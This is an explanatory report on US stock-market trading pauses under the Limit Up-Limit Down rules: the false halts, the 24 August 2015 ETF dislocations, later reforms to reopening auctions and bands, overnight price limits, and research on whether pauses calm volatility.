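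A pause caused by a wrong band looks the same in the log as a correct pause. Telling them apart requires recalculating the proper band for each moment and checking whether the quote would have stayed at the band's edge for 15 seconds. The result is only approximate, because traders were reacting to the wrong bands and might have quoted differently under the right ones. GameStop, one of the affected stocks, is volatile enough to pause even when the bands are correct.

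It is also unclear what an exchange can do once it has identified a false halt. In a notice reprinted in Markets Media's *NYSE Equities* (2024), the NYSE promised to consider erroneous halts "for potential busts", meaning cancellations. Angel asked publicly how anyone could cancel a halt after the fact. An exchange can reverse a trade by returning the shares and the money. It can also cancel trades made at a bad price when a stock reopens, but it can't restore the trades people would have made during the pause.

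### True prices that looked like errors

Besides the halts that exchanges impose, trading firms have automatic stops of their own, and some of these probably shut down healthy systems on 24 August 2015. A market maker's program typically watches the gap between a fund's price and the value of its basket, which is usually a few hundredths of a percent. If the program calculates a gap of 20%, either market prices are severely distorted or the data are wrong. Trading on wrong data can lose a lot of money quickly, so it is good practice to stop and have someone check.

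According to Wilson and colleagues, such fail-safes "likely" treated the real but extreme prices that morning as faults in data feeds or other systems, and firms left the market briefly until they could confirm the prices. IVV's lowest price was at least 18 percentage points further below Friday's close than that of SPY, a nearly identical fund. That difference was hundreds of times larger than the gaps these programs normally handled.

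The programs' logic was reasonable for ordinary days. What matters is how often each explanation produces a gap of that size:

odds of a data fault = frequency of faults that show such a gap ÷ frequency of real gaps of that size

If, hypothetically, faulty data show a 20% gap on one day in 500 and the market produces a real one on one day in 5,000, the odds are ten to one that the data are wrong, and the firm should stop. But on 24 August, the halt in S&P 500 futures and the heavy trading before the open were signs of a real disturbance. If a real gap is a hundred times more likely on such a morning, the odds become ten to one that the price is genuine. A fail-safe based only on the size of the gap can't take those signs into account.

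Firms also have little reason to set these fail-safes more loosely. A market maker that stops unnecessarily loses a few minutes' profit, whereas one that keeps trading on bad data might lose far more. The firm doesn't bear the cost to investors who are trying to sell at that moment.

The evidence for this route is weaker than for the other two. It comes from the NYSE's review, for which the consultancy McKinsey interviewed market participants, and Wilson and colleagues do not count the firms or systems that shut down. Market makers may also have preferred to blame a fail-safe when they had partly chosen to stay out of the market. Some firms instead stopped because they had reached the risk limits that SEC rules require, and a person had to override the limit before they could post more orders. Those stops were not false halts, because the risk the limits measured was real.

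### Why a wider band is a poor cure

No false market halt on the scale of June 2024 seems to have been reported in 2025 or 2026. Halts after real falls have been fairly common. South Korea's exchange stopped trading in its main market for 20 minutes on 6 November 2026, when the KOSPI index fell more than 8% below its previous close. It was the exchange operator's tenth use of a circuit breaker that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

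The problem of bad reference prices could return in the United States as trading hours lengthen. The LULD Plan Operating Committee is preparing price bands for overnight trading, when there are fewer trades to calculate a reference price from. Participants at an SEC roundtable warned that the proposed limits for round-the-clock trading could leave stocks at unrealistic prices (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*).

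Wide quotes, faulty software and overcautious fail-safes all produced false halts by supplying a bad baseline, even though there may have been nothing wrong with the security or the trading firm. Loosening the limit to prevent such halts would sacrifice too much protection. For the fund with a $30 reference price, the band would have to extend more than 33% in each direction to include the true price of $20. Around a correct reference price, a band that wide would let a security lose a third of its value without a pause. Checking the baseline against a second source would sacrifice less protection. The previous day's close would have shown immediately that the $30 midpoint was wrong, and a market maker that doubted a fund's price on 24 August could have checked it against the futures.

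## How halts in some securities upset the pricing of others

Market makers use the prices of a fund's holdings to price the fund, so a pause in one share can help trigger a pause in a fund that holds it. Market makers, fund companies and the NYSE all said that a loop of this kind occurred on 24 August 2015. The loop explains part of what went wrong, but it doesn't explain some of the worst fund prices that morning.

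### From a halted share to a halted fund

Suppose a fund holds equal dollar amounts of stock in ten companies and is worth $100 a share. A market maker normally bids a few hundredths of a percent below that, say $99.97. When it buys a fund share at that price, it immediately sells $10 of each company's stock, so it loses almost nothing if prices fall generally.

Now trading in three of the companies is paused or has not yet opened. Their last prices are out of date, and the shares may reopen much lower. The market maker has to guess what $30 of the basket is worth. It also can't sell those shares, so it can offset the risk on only $70 of each fund share it buys and has to carry the risk on the other $30 until trading resumes.

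The market maker responds by lowering its bid, bidding for fewer shares or leaving the market. Sell orders with no minimum price then use up the remaining bids at lower and lower prices. If the selling keeps the fund's price at its lower band, trading in the fund pauses too.

That pause affects everyone who was relying on the fund. A dealer buying a similar fund may have been selling this one to offset the risk, and can no longer do so. Options on the fund, which are contracts to buy or sell it at a set price, also stop trading. Dealers who have lost a price or a hedge bid less for whatever else they trade, which moves more securities towards their bands. A falling fund can also push down share prices, because a dealer who buys the fund sells the shares it holds.

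Traders and fund executives described much of this sequence to Barron's magazine within weeks. The article, reprinted by InvestSMART as *The great ETF debacle explained* (2015), reports that the halts in shares and funds "seem to have spawned even more trading halts". Global X, a fund company, adds that orders piled up during the halts while market makers widened their quotes or withdrew their bids.

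### What three missing prices do to a fund's value

Suppose the market maker thinks each of the three halted prices could be wrong by 10%. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the doubt about the fund is:

share of the basket halted × doubt about each halted price = 30% × 10% = 3%

On a $100 fund, that is $3, a hundred times the usual margin of three cents. A careful market maker might now bid $97 or less.

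When the whole market is falling, nearly all of the old prices are too high, so the errors don't cancel, and the error in the fund's value stays at 3% however many companies it holds. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel. The typical error in the fund's value would then be about 1.7%, and holding more companies would reduce it further. In a fund with 500 equal holdings, 150 of them halted, unrelated errors of 10% would typically produce an error of only about 0.25% in the fund's value.

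A dealer can try to estimate a halted share's price from a similar company's shares or from index futures. This was difficult on 24 August, according to a BlackRock analysis reprinted by Hedge Fund Alpha. JPMorgan's shares fell sharply while those of Morgan Stanley, another large bank, did not. S&P 500 futures traded 1.66% below the value of the shares they track, a gap dozens of times wider than a market maker's normal margin. BlackRock says many market makers stopped arbitrage in US share funds because they could no longer tell when a fund was cheap.

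This arithmetic also limits how much of the discounts missing prices can explain. InvestmentNews' *High-frequency traders offer three solutions to solve ETF trouble when volatility spikes* reports an estimate by Marko Kolanovic, a strategist at JPMorgan, that at 9:36 IVV was about 20% below its fair value and the equal-weight fund RSP about 30% below. With three holdings in ten halted, a 20% discount would make sense only if each halted company had lost two-thirds of its value. Probably no dealer believed that. Discounts of this size suggest that the dealers' carefully priced bids were gone and that market orders were being filled at the much lower bids that remained.

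### Why market makers withdrew

Wilson and colleagues list nine reasons for the withdrawal, and halts in individual shares are only one of them. Several others concern hedging. When shares are hard to sell, dealers usually sell index futures instead, but futures have their own price limits, and both the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100 futures were at their limits as the share market opened. If traders think the index is worth less than the limit price, many want to sell the future and hardly anyone wants to buy it. A dealer who has just bought a fund then has to wait behind the other sellers to hedge.

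Short-sale restrictions were another obstacle to hedging. During the day they applied to companies making up more than 37% of the S&P 500's market value and more than half of the Nasdaq-100's, according to the SEC staff summary that Hedge Fund Alpha reprints. Nadig doubted that they contributed to the disorder. Dealers could avoid the restrictions by selling futures or shares they already owned, so the restrictions probably mattered most in the opening minutes, when the futures were at their limits.

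Firms also feared that the market-wide circuit breaker would trip and leave them holding whatever they had just bought. The fear was reasonable, even though the breaker followed the official S&P 500 index, which stayed well short of the 7% trigger. The value of SPY's holdings, calculated from live trades, fell by 8%. Nasdaq's chief economist told an SEC advisory committee that the breaker might have tripped if it had followed the futures or the live value of the shares (Hatheway 2016, *Statement of Frank Hatheway*).

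Exchanges were more likely to cancel a purchase the further a fund's price had fallen, so the risk of cancellation discouraged the bids that were most needed.

Each firm also sets its own internal risk limits, and a limit that suits an ordinary morning can be too low when there is several times the usual trading. BlackRock reported that market makers also had to restart their automated pricing systems by hand after each pause, and that many did not have enough staff for so many pauses. A fund could therefore reopen with few market makers present even if its holdings were trading normally.

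Most of these obstacles would have existed without LULD, because the price limits on futures, the short-sale restrictions, the risk limits and the market-wide breaker all come from other rules. Wilson and colleagues do not estimate how much each one mattered, and their list relies on the firms' own accounts.

### QQQ fell without missing prices

QQQ is the clearest exception to the loop. Its holdings all opened on time, and the most actively traded Nasdaq company shares had only three pauses among them all day, so dealers had live prices for nearly all its holdings. QQQ still fell to more than 17% below Friday's close, without pausing.

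*Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), a study by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research for the SEC, shows how hard it was to hedge QQQ. The Nasdaq-100 future stayed a quarter of a point above its price limit for more than seven minutes, while the number of contracts waiting for a buyer grew to over 1,400. Even after QQQ had recovered past the future, the future's offer price did not move for another two minutes. Dealers could see roughly what QQQ was worth but had trouble offsetting the risk of buying it. That difficulty and the rush of sell orders seem to have been enough to cause a deep discount.

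### Three funds with the same holdings

SPY, IVV and Vanguard's VOO all track the S&P 500, so any gaps in the prices of the index's shares affected all three funds equally. SPY and VOO stayed fairly close to the S&P 500 future, while IVV plunged. Between IVV's two pauses, its spread, the gap between the best bid and the best offer, was more than 250 times its usual width. The spreads in SPY and VOO were about six times as wide as usual.

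Barbara Novick, vice chairman of BlackRock, told Barron's that share funds had trouble mainly because the shares they held had trouble. IVV, a BlackRock fund, fell much further than its two rivals, which held the same shares, so trouble in the shares can't explain the difference.

Turnover, the big difference between SPY and IVV, can't explain the difference between IVV and VOO either. Those two funds have about the same turnover, and their trading volume rose about equally that morning. They differed more in waiting orders. Data from Gerig and Murphy imply that IVV had about a fortieth of its normal number in the first minute, and VOO about a tenth. Public data don't show why dealers withdrew so much more completely from IVV.

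### Funds whose holdings were closed

Missing prices alone do not necessarily cause disorder. The Tokyo exchange is closed during US trading hours, so a fund of Japanese shares always trades in the US without current prices for its holdings. WisdomTree's *ETFs* (2016) reports that the company's large Japan fund, DXJ, traded in an orderly way on 24 August. WisdomTree attributes this to the clear closing prices in Tokyo, from which traders could estimate where the shares would open next. It says the repeated halts in US shares left traders with no clear starting point for such estimates.

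That explanation is incomplete, because a New York share that had not yet opened also had a clear closing price, from Friday, and was often trading on other venues. Habit probably matters more. Dealers in a Japan fund estimate its value every day and have models for doing so. According to Wilson and colleagues, market participants indicated that they priced US share funds differently, and were perhaps used to having live prices for the holdings.

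Gerig and Murphy's figures for Tier 2 funds, which all had the same wide bands, are consistent with this. About 10% of the international funds paused, compared with 31% of the US share funds. The international funds also had smaller volume spikes and lost less liquidity, which would account for some of the difference. The international group includes funds of European shares, which were trading at the time.

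Dealers in bond funds also rely on estimates, because many bonds rarely trade. *U.S. Bond ETFs Resilient on August 24*, by the investment fund trade association ICI, examined 15 bond funds with at least $5 billion in assets each. Their average discount was 0.15% on 24 August, compared with 0.05% on the previous trading day and 0.06% on the next. This was a mild test, because investors had less reason to sell bonds that morning. Still, the results for both groups of funds suggest that dealers can work without live prices when they expect not to have them.

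### Effects on options and futures

Cornerstone's work for the SEC also examined the last step in the loop, where a halted fund disrupts the markets that depend on it. For 462 ETFs with listed options, the analysts compared the first half hour of trading on 24 August with the same half hour on the next five trading days. When measuring spreads, they excluded the time during pauses.

| Pauses on 24 August | Number of funds | Fund's spread compared with normal | Options' spread compared with normal | Time the fund was paused | Time its options had no firm quotes |
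| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 372 | 6.0 times | 2.2 times | 0% | 2.3% |
| 1–3 | 40 | 16.7 times | 1.8 times | 35.1% | 60.4% |
| 4 or more | 50 | 24.0 times | 2.0 times | 83.4% | 94.8% |

The last column includes the pauses themselves, when options could not trade. Excluding those pauses, options on funds with one to three pauses lacked firm quotes for roughly two-fifths of the time the fund was open, and options on funds with four or more pauses lacked them for roughly two-thirds. Options dealers therefore often did not give firm quotes after a fund reopened, as expected from the loop.

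However, when dealers did quote options on halted funds, their spreads had widened no more than those on other funds. Dealers kept quoting most options on IVV while it was trading far below the other S&P 500 funds, except during its steepest falls. They probably did not need a reliable price for IVV because they could value the index from SPY or the futures. The average spread in SPY options also rose, from 33 cents to $4.22, although SPY never paused.

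The iShares fund IJH and its rival MDY both track medium-sized US companies, and IJH's fall seems to have affected MDY's price. IJH fell by more than 20% and paused three times. MDY had been trading close to the index future, but temporarily moved away from it after IJH's first pause. From 30 seconds before IJH reopened until it paused again, about 6% of a normal day's volume changed hands in MDY, compared with 1% for the index future. The analysts concluded that traders seemed more willing to use MDY than the future for arbitrage. If traders were buying cheap IJH shares and selling MDY against them, they were passing some of IJH's fall on to MDY.

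Trading in the S&P 500 future was disrupted much less than trading in the funds, with a spread only about 50% wider than usual. After the opening minutes, dealers in S&P 500 funds could probably hedge with the future and SPY, so a shortage of hedges is a weaker explanation for IVV's collapse.

Cornerstone described the work as exploratory and did not try to separate the effect of pauses from other influences. Funds under the heaviest selling would have had both more pauses and wider spreads even if pauses did no harm. The firm suggested looking at the options market immediately before each halt. A halt may have protected investors if options on the fund were already trading badly, but it probably helped less if they were trading well. The published analysis does not include that test.

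### How much of the disorder came from halts

Wilson and colleagues thought the pauses were "likely effective at dampening volatility to some degree", but that their number and speed also slowed the recovery. BlackRock similarly wrote that the pauses curbed the falls and then delayed the rebound. WisdomTree was more critical, saying the halts "took liquidity out of the marketplace". The NYSE operates many of these pauses, and fund companies had reason to blame the trading rules for their funds' behaviour, so none of them was neutral. Their views are compatible if the pauses helped during the fall and did harm afterwards.

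Nobody has reliably measured how much halts contributed. Hatheway warned that with only one such event to study, cause and effect were "deeply intertwined". But halts did not start the plunge. QQQ's fall didn't require a halt, and RSP had fallen far enough to trigger a pause within half a minute of the open, when the last price of any share that had already paused was only seconds old.

Halts in company shares were probably also a minor cause of the mispricing in large funds. Companies whose stock usually trades more than a million shares a day, including most of the S&P 500, had only 58 pauses in total that day. Trading paused in only one of the six very large companies whose shares fell more than 20%. Late openings affected many more of the funds' holdings, but those shares could still trade on other venues.

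Pauses in the funds themselves probably did more damage. Funds with four or more pauses were closed for an average of 25 of the first 30 minutes, and arbitrageurs cannot correct a fund's price while it is closed. QQQ, which never paused, lost its discount in about seven minutes, while abnormal discounts lasted about an hour among the 50 largest US share funds in ICI's data. QQQ's much heavier trading explains some of that difference, but the repeated closures are a likely reason prices in many other funds stayed wrong for so long.

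## Why the same funds were halted again and again, and how reopening was changed

A single five-minute pause would have done limited harm to most funds on 24 August 2015, but repeated pauses made the harm much worse. Trading paused five times or more in seventy-nine securities, and some pauses came within a minute of a reopening, according to ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines*. The price bands were half as wide during most of the recovery as during the first plunge, and the auctions that ended the pauses often left large numbers of orders unfilled.

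### Wide bands for the fall, narrow bands for the recovery

Suppose a Tier 1 fund opens at $100, drops to $80 because buyers are scarce, and then climbs back to $100. It falls before 9:45, when its bands are 10% wide on each side, and recovers afterwards, when they are 5%. Assume that the fund trades at $80 long enough for its reference price to settle there, but that the price otherwise moves too fast for the five-minute average to follow, so the reference price changes only when the fund reopens. Assume also that each auction reopens the fund exactly at the edge of the band where it stopped. Trading then pauses at these prices:

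| Pause | Falling, with 10% bands | Recovering, with 5% bands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $90.00 | $84.00 |
| 2 | $81.00 | $88.20 |
| 3 | – | $92.61 |
| 4 | – | $97.24 |

After the second pause on the way down, the lower band is $72.90, so the fund can fall to $80 without pausing again. On the way up, it pauses four times before the upper band includes $100. The pauses total at least 10 minutes during the fall and at least 20 during the recovery. If the bands had stayed at 10%, the fund would have paused twice during the recovery, at $88.00 and $96.80.

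The number of pauses depends heavily on the assumption about the auctions. If the first auction on the way up could set a price of $100, one pause would be enough. A slow recovery might need no pauses, because the reference price would rise along with the market price.

RSP's four pauses on the way down and six on the way up roughly fit the pattern. But by the same arithmetic, a recovery from its lowest price of $43.77 to $71 would have taken nine pauses. Either some of its auctions set prices outside the band, or the low was a stray trade well below the reference price.

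One market maker told the NYSE's reviewers that the doubled bands meant "elevator down" at the open and "stairs up" at 9:45. The day's figures support this. Wilson and colleagues report that over 60% of the halts came on rising prices, and that 88% of those came after the bands narrowed. More than half of the day's halts therefore stopped a price rising against the narrower bands. Fifty halts, about 4% of the total, came at 9:45 itself.

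These figures overstate the effect of narrowing the bands, because much of the recovery took place after 9:45. Wider bands would have prevented only some of those pauses, and in the example they prevent two of the four.

Wilson and colleagues suggested keeping the doubled bands for any security that had fallen during the open, at least until it returned to its opening price. Another option was to start with one width and widen the bands after each halt, as futures exchanges do. Both would help prices recover but would also make it harder for traders to know where the bands were.

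Nadig expected the SEC to reconsider whether price rises and falls should have the same limits, since ordinary investors worry mainly about falls. But an upper band also protects people from buying at an absurdly high price, as some customers did when Berkshire Hathaway's shares spiked in June 2024. The bands are still the same width in both directions.

### Reopenings that led straight to another pause

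NYSE Arca, which listed most of the halted funds, used auction collars to keep each reopening price close to the last sale before the pause. The price could differ by no more than 1% for securities above $50, 2% for those between $25 and $50, and 5% for cheaper ones. Collars prevent a typing error or a brief shortage of orders from producing a wild price, but when a fund's price had fallen 20% below its value, they also prevented the auction from correcting the price.

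Suppose trading in the example fund has paused at $84 on its way up. Buyers want 50,000 shares and would pay up to $100, but sellers offer only 10,000 at or below $84.84, the highest price a 1% collar allows. The auction trades those 10,000 shares and leaves orders for 40,000 unfilled. The remaining buyers quickly bid the price up to the new upper band of about $89.08. If nobody sells them enough shares at that price within 15 seconds, trading pauses again.

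SEC staff found both effects in the data. In a passage quoted by The Trade, they wrote that reopening prices varied much less on NYSE Arca than on other listing exchanges, but that Arca's auctions "left many unexecuted order imbalances".

NYSE Arca acknowledged in a filing printed in the Federal Register (2015) that its collars had been too narrow. That December, it announced a plan to widen them to 3%, 5% and 10% (NYSE Arca, 2015). Wider collars alone would not have helped the fund in the example. If every auction reopens it at the top of the collar, it takes three pauses to recover with either a 1% or a 3% collar.

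The exchanges also followed different procedures during a pause. Some returned waiting orders to brokers, while others held them until the listing exchange reopened the security. After ten minutes, other venues could resume trading without waiting for the listing exchange. Orders that might have balanced one another in a single auction were therefore spread among several venues. Wilson and colleagues found that unfilled orders on other exchanges sometimes pushed a security into another pause soon after it reopened. They wanted all these orders sent to the listing exchange, but other exchanges had a financial reason to keep them.

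Some securities also reopened two or three milliseconds before their new price bands arrived, since exchanges did not have to wait for the bands. Some dropped sharply in this gap and paused again as soon as the bands arrived. Counting both first openings and reopenings, 4,059 trades in 453 securities took place outside the bands that day, excluding Nasdaq-listed securities. These trades involved only about 825,000 shares, a tiny part of the day's volume, but a few trades at a very low price can be enough to start another pause.

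### One long pause instead of several short ones

One market participant told the NYSE's reviewers that halts should be based on liquidity rather than time, and the exchanges moved in that direction. Under a common procedure described in an SEC notice, the listing exchange checks at the end of a pause whether the auction can fill all the market orders at a price inside the collars. If it can't, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the collar on the side with excess orders, repeating this until the auction succeeds.

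Suppose the fund has again paused at $84 and buyers would pay $100. For illustration, say the upper collar starts 5% above $84 and rises by the same amount with each extension. The highest reopening price allowed is $88.20 after five minutes, $92.40 after ten, $96.60 after fifteen and $100.80 after twenty, so the fund reopens at $100 after a single 20-minute pause.

That is as long as the four separate pauses in the earlier example combined, so the procedure reduces the number of pauses but may not reduce the time a fund is closed. Its advantage is that nobody sells at $84 or $88 during a brief opening, and the reopening price reflects all the waiting orders.

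The new auctions could work only if other venues waited for them. Amendment 12 to the LULD plan, which the SEC approved on 19 January 2017, made them wait. A pause now lasts until the listing exchange reopens the security, even if that takes more than ten minutes. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* explains that no venue may resume trading without price bands, which closed the millisecond gap. A venue that hasn't yet received the bands may calculate its own from the same reference price.

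The amendment makes an exception for a technical failure at the listing exchange, because a security could otherwise stay closed indefinitely. Other venues may then resume trading after at least ten minutes. The price at the edge of the band where trading stopped becomes the reference price, and the bands are three times their usual width for the first 30 seconds. If trading in the fund stopped at $84 with 5% bands, it could trade between $71.40 and $96.60 during that time.

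Traders also need to know whether a pause is about to end. Amendment 13, approved in April 2017, therefore requires the central processor to publish the auction's reference price, collars and number of extensions, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Thirteenth Amendment*. The exchanges introduced the new reopening procedure on 20 November 2017.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that extending pauses in company shares could make fund prices worse for longer. They judged that more reliable reopening prices would outweigh this, because market makers would be willing to trade more once they trusted the price.

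It is hard to tell whether these changes reduced repeat pauses. The exchanges told the SEC in 2018 that prices had been stable after reopenings and that the new procedure had worked well in the volatile markets of that February. But the SEC (2019) noted in its order on a later amendment that the exchanges had not yet published any data analysis of Amendments 12 and 13. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's annual report for 2025 gives the total number of pauses, but not how many were repeats in the same security. The reasoning behind the new procedure is convincing, but nobody has measured its effect on a morning like 24 August.

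### The end of doubled bands at the open

Amendment 18, approved on 11 April 2019, made LULD permanent and ended the doubled bands in the first 15 minutes of trading. It also ended them in the last 25 minutes for Tier 2 securities priced above $3.

The exchanges had found that the narrowing of the price bands at 9:45 was causing pauses. More than 21% of all limit states and pauses came in the next five minutes, which make up little more than 1% of the trading day. Many of these were unrelated to market volatility.

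Ending the doubled bands also risked causing more halts. When the exchanges applied the narrower bands to past data, they found that limit states and pauses at the open could triple for ETPs and quadruple for securities in general. They expected the real increase to be much smaller because traders would learn to quote within the new bands. The SEC could not test that prediction in advance, but it approved the change, partly because the wide bands had let through many mistaken trades that exchanges later had to consider cancelling.

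The prediction seems to have been broadly right. In a later proposal, the exchanges told the SEC that traders had adjusted to the narrower bands. In 2025 there were about seven pauses a day across all US securities in the first fifteen minutes of trading, still about five times as many per minute as in the middle of the day.

In the worked example, Amendment 18 makes the fall as slow as the recovery. With 5% bands throughout, the fund pauses four times instead of two on its way down to $80, at $95.00, $90.25, $85.74 and $81.45. The extra pauses give buyers more time to appear before the price reaches $80. If they don't appear, a plunge like the one in 2015 could now produce more pauses in its first minutes than that one did. To prevent these extra pauses, the new reopening procedure would have to find the right price at the first auction.

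### The 15-second filter and the record since

The latest figures from the LULD Plan Operating Committee show that the number of pauses is rising, but more slowly than the number of limit states:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 | +29.2% |
| Pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 | +22.5% |
| Pauses as a share of limit states | 11.7% | 11.1% | |
| Pauses from 9:30 to 9:45 | 1,719 | 1,823 | +6% |
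| Pauses on the median day | 31 | 37 | +19% |

The committee saw no need to change the width of the bands. However, the pause totals for 2025 are of little use in judging how LULD would cope with another day like 24 August 2015. ETPs averaged fewer than two pauses a day in 2025, roughly 4% of the total, compared with more than 80% on 24 August 2015. Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more accounted for about 65% of the 2025 pauses. On nine days out of ten, the whole market had no more than about 76 pauses.

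The 15-second limit state gives traders time to clear the quote at the band's edge before a pause is triggered. In 2025, 11.1% of limit states led to a pause, so there could have been nine times as many pauses if every quote at the edge of a band had caused one immediately.

Two studies cited by the SEC found that over 90% of limit states ended in less than five seconds. About 11% lasted the full 15 seconds in 2025, so few seem to end between the fifth second and the fifteenth. The two figures come from different years, but together they suggest that waiting 20 seconds instead of 15 would not prevent many more pauses.

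Proposals after August 2015 called for much longer waits before trading stopped. A subcommittee of the SEC's advisory committee on market structure wanted trading to continue at the band price for two minutes, as in futures markets. If the pressure had not eased by then, trading would stop for two minutes while people changed or cancelled their orders, and would then resume without the usual reopening auction. Eric Noll, who chaired the subcommittee, said too few people took part in those auctions, according to Markets Media's *EMSAC Looks to Reduce Trading Halts* (2016). The whole process would take four minutes, with some trading possible in the first two, compared with at least five and a quarter minutes for a limit state followed by an ordinary pause.

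Venu Palaparthi of the trading firm Virtu Financial supported the idea, comparing a halt to restarting a computer when refreshing the page would do. The difference matters to firms that have to restart their pricing systems by hand after each pause, as many did on 24 August.

A longer limit state has a drawback because it holds the price at the edge of the band for longer. If bad news has cut a fund's value from $100 to $80, nobody will buy it at a lower band of $95, and waiting two minutes only delays the auction that could set the right price. Wilson and colleagues also warned that orders might build up outside the band during the wait. They recommended more study, and the limit state still lasts 15 seconds.

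### Why the SEC refused narrower bands for funds

In October 2023 the exchanges proposed Amendment 23, which would have moved nearly all ETPs into Tier 1. More than 2,000 were in Tier 2 at the time, mostly because they traded too little to qualify for Tier 1. The band for an ordinary fund priced above $3 would have narrowed from 10% to 5%. Funds based on a single company's stock would have been in the same tier as that stock.

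The exchanges had a plausible case for applying a 5% band to Tier 2 funds. A diversified fund should be steadier than one company's shares, and their data suggested that Tier 2 funds were less volatile than the large companies in Tier 1. They also looked at trades that the 5% band would have prevented. In most cases, the price moved back within five or ten minutes, which suggested that someone had traded at a bad price during a brief shortage of orders. BlackRock and other fund companies supported the change.

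The SEC rejected the proposal for narrower bands on 16 September 2024. In its Federal Register order, it warned that they could cause excessive pauses in some of these funds and interrupt trades that reflected a real change in value. It also found serious faults in the exchanges' evidence.

The exchanges' measure of price reversals was biased. Suppose a fund has a bid of $9 and an offer of $11, someone sells at $9, and five minutes later the bid and offer have not changed. The exchanges would compare the $9 sale with the later midpoint of $10 and count a reversal. When they compared midpoints with midpoints, one of their measures fell from 74% to 52%, which the SEC called "little better than chance". Counted by number of trades, reversals still occurred more than 60% of the time, but the SEC took this to mean that small trades were more likely to reverse.

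The measure of volatility was also biased. The exchanges calculated how much each fund's quoted price changed from one second to the next. A trading day has 23,400 seconds, but the median unleveraged Tier 2 fund had only about 2,900 quote updates a day, so its quoted price did not change in at least 20,500 of those seconds. This made the fund look less volatile than it was.

The averages were also a poor guide to most of the funds concerned, because twenty heavily traded funds accounted for 80% of the shares traded in all Tier 2 ETPs. When a fund trades only a few times an hour, more news may arrive between trades, so its price can jump by more than 5% for good reason.

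These objections show only that the exchanges had not made their case, not that narrower bands would do harm. The SEC was also stricter than in 2019, when it approved narrower bands at the open despite a forecast that pauses could multiply. But in 2019 the exchanges had evidence that the old bands were causing needless pauses. In 2024 their best evidence that the wider bands were hurting investors largely disappeared once they corrected their method.

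### Bands without automatic pauses overnight

US exchanges now plan to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week. Few people trade at night, so a small order can move prices a long way. The LULD bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., and in May 2026 the exchanges proposed separate protection for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The SEC approved the proposal as Amendment 27 on 5 August 2026, after receiving no public comments.

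The overnight bands stay fixed all night and use two reference prices, the official closing price and the last sale of at least one standard trading unit as of 7:45 p.m. The second price is included because the closing price may be out of date when overnight trading begins. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $50 and falls to $45 by 7:45 p.m., it can trade between $36 and $60 overnight. For stocks that closed at $1 or more, each band must also be at least $3 from its reference price, so if both reference prices are $10, the limits are $7 and $13.

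Reaching a price band overnight does not start an automatic pause. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the listing exchange may stop trading if the bands are preventing the market from finding a fair price, and the security then stays closed for the rest of the overnight session. This prevents the cycle of pausing and reopening that kept funds closed in 2015, but a stock whose value has fallen 30% may be stuck at the edge of its band for hours if the exchange doesn't act.

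The exchanges chose 20% because private trading venues already used that limit at night. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), they call the arrangement temporary and say they expect to replace it with bands that move with the price, as the daytime bands do. They plan to base the new bands on data from the first months of overnight trading, which was due to begin late on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026).

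## What research finds about whether pauses calm markets

Markets are usually rougher after a pause than on an ordinary day, but this doesn't show that the pause made them rougher. A pause begins because something has already disturbed the price, and the disturbance may carry on whether or not trading stops. The effect of a pause is a difference:

effect of a pause = volatility after the pause − volatility there would have been without it

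Volatility here means how much a price swings over a given period. Researchers can observe volatility after a pause, but they need a stand-in for what it would have been without the pause, and their conclusions depend heavily on which stand-in they choose.

In *Nasdaq trading halts*, Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002) studied halts that Nasdaq called because of company news. When trading resumed after a five-minute period for posting quotes, volatility was more than nine times its normal level and spreads more than doubled. Much of that increase may come from the news itself, because the comparison was with normal trading. Trading was calmer after halts that ended the next morning, following a 90-minute quoting period. The longer quoting period may have helped, but traders had also had a night to think about the news.

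### Comparing halts with similar price moves

A better comparison for a halt is a moment when the price moved just as much but trading continued. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) called such moments "pseudohalts" in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*. They matched each NYSE halt with periods of the same length, at the same time of day, in which the stock's price had moved by the same amount relative to the market.

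Lee and colleagues found that on the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility was 50–115% higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, while the extra volume lasted into the third day. When they controlled for press coverage, the effect of the halt shrank but did not disappear.

Unlike LULD pauses, these halts began when exchange officials chose and could last for hours. An official who stops trading often knows that important news is coming, whereas a pseudohalt is matched only on the price move so far. If the halted stocks had more news to absorb, they would have been more volatile afterwards even without a halt. Higher volume is also not harmful in itself, since people who could not trade during the halt had delayed orders to place.

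Automatic pauses do not depend on an official's judgement. In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) started with all 1,513 automatic pauses on Nasdaq from June 2010 to June 2014, first under the single-stock breakers and then under LULD. They kept 195 pauses, in 166 stocks, that had enough trading around them and were at least two hours from the next pause. They compared these with 1,755 occasions when the same stocks had moved more than 5% within five minutes between January 2009 and May 2010, before these pauses existed.

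They measured how much volatility had changed since an hour before each event, then subtracted the comparison group's change from the paused group's. For example, if volatility rose by 60 units around the pauses and 20 around the comparison moves, they would attribute the other 40 to the pauses.

After a pause, volatility was about twice as high as it would have been in a market without pauses, and the difference lasted about 30 minutes. Spreads were about 20% wider over the following hour. The journal version, *How effective are trading pauses?* (2019), again concluded that pauses "cause extra volatility" instead of cooling markets off.

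A weakness of the 2017 version, however, is that its comparison group includes every move above 5%. The single-stock breakers required a 10% move, and so did LULD for most Tier 2 stocks during the main part of the day. The comparison group therefore probably contains many milder shocks, which would have calmed sooner with or without a pause.

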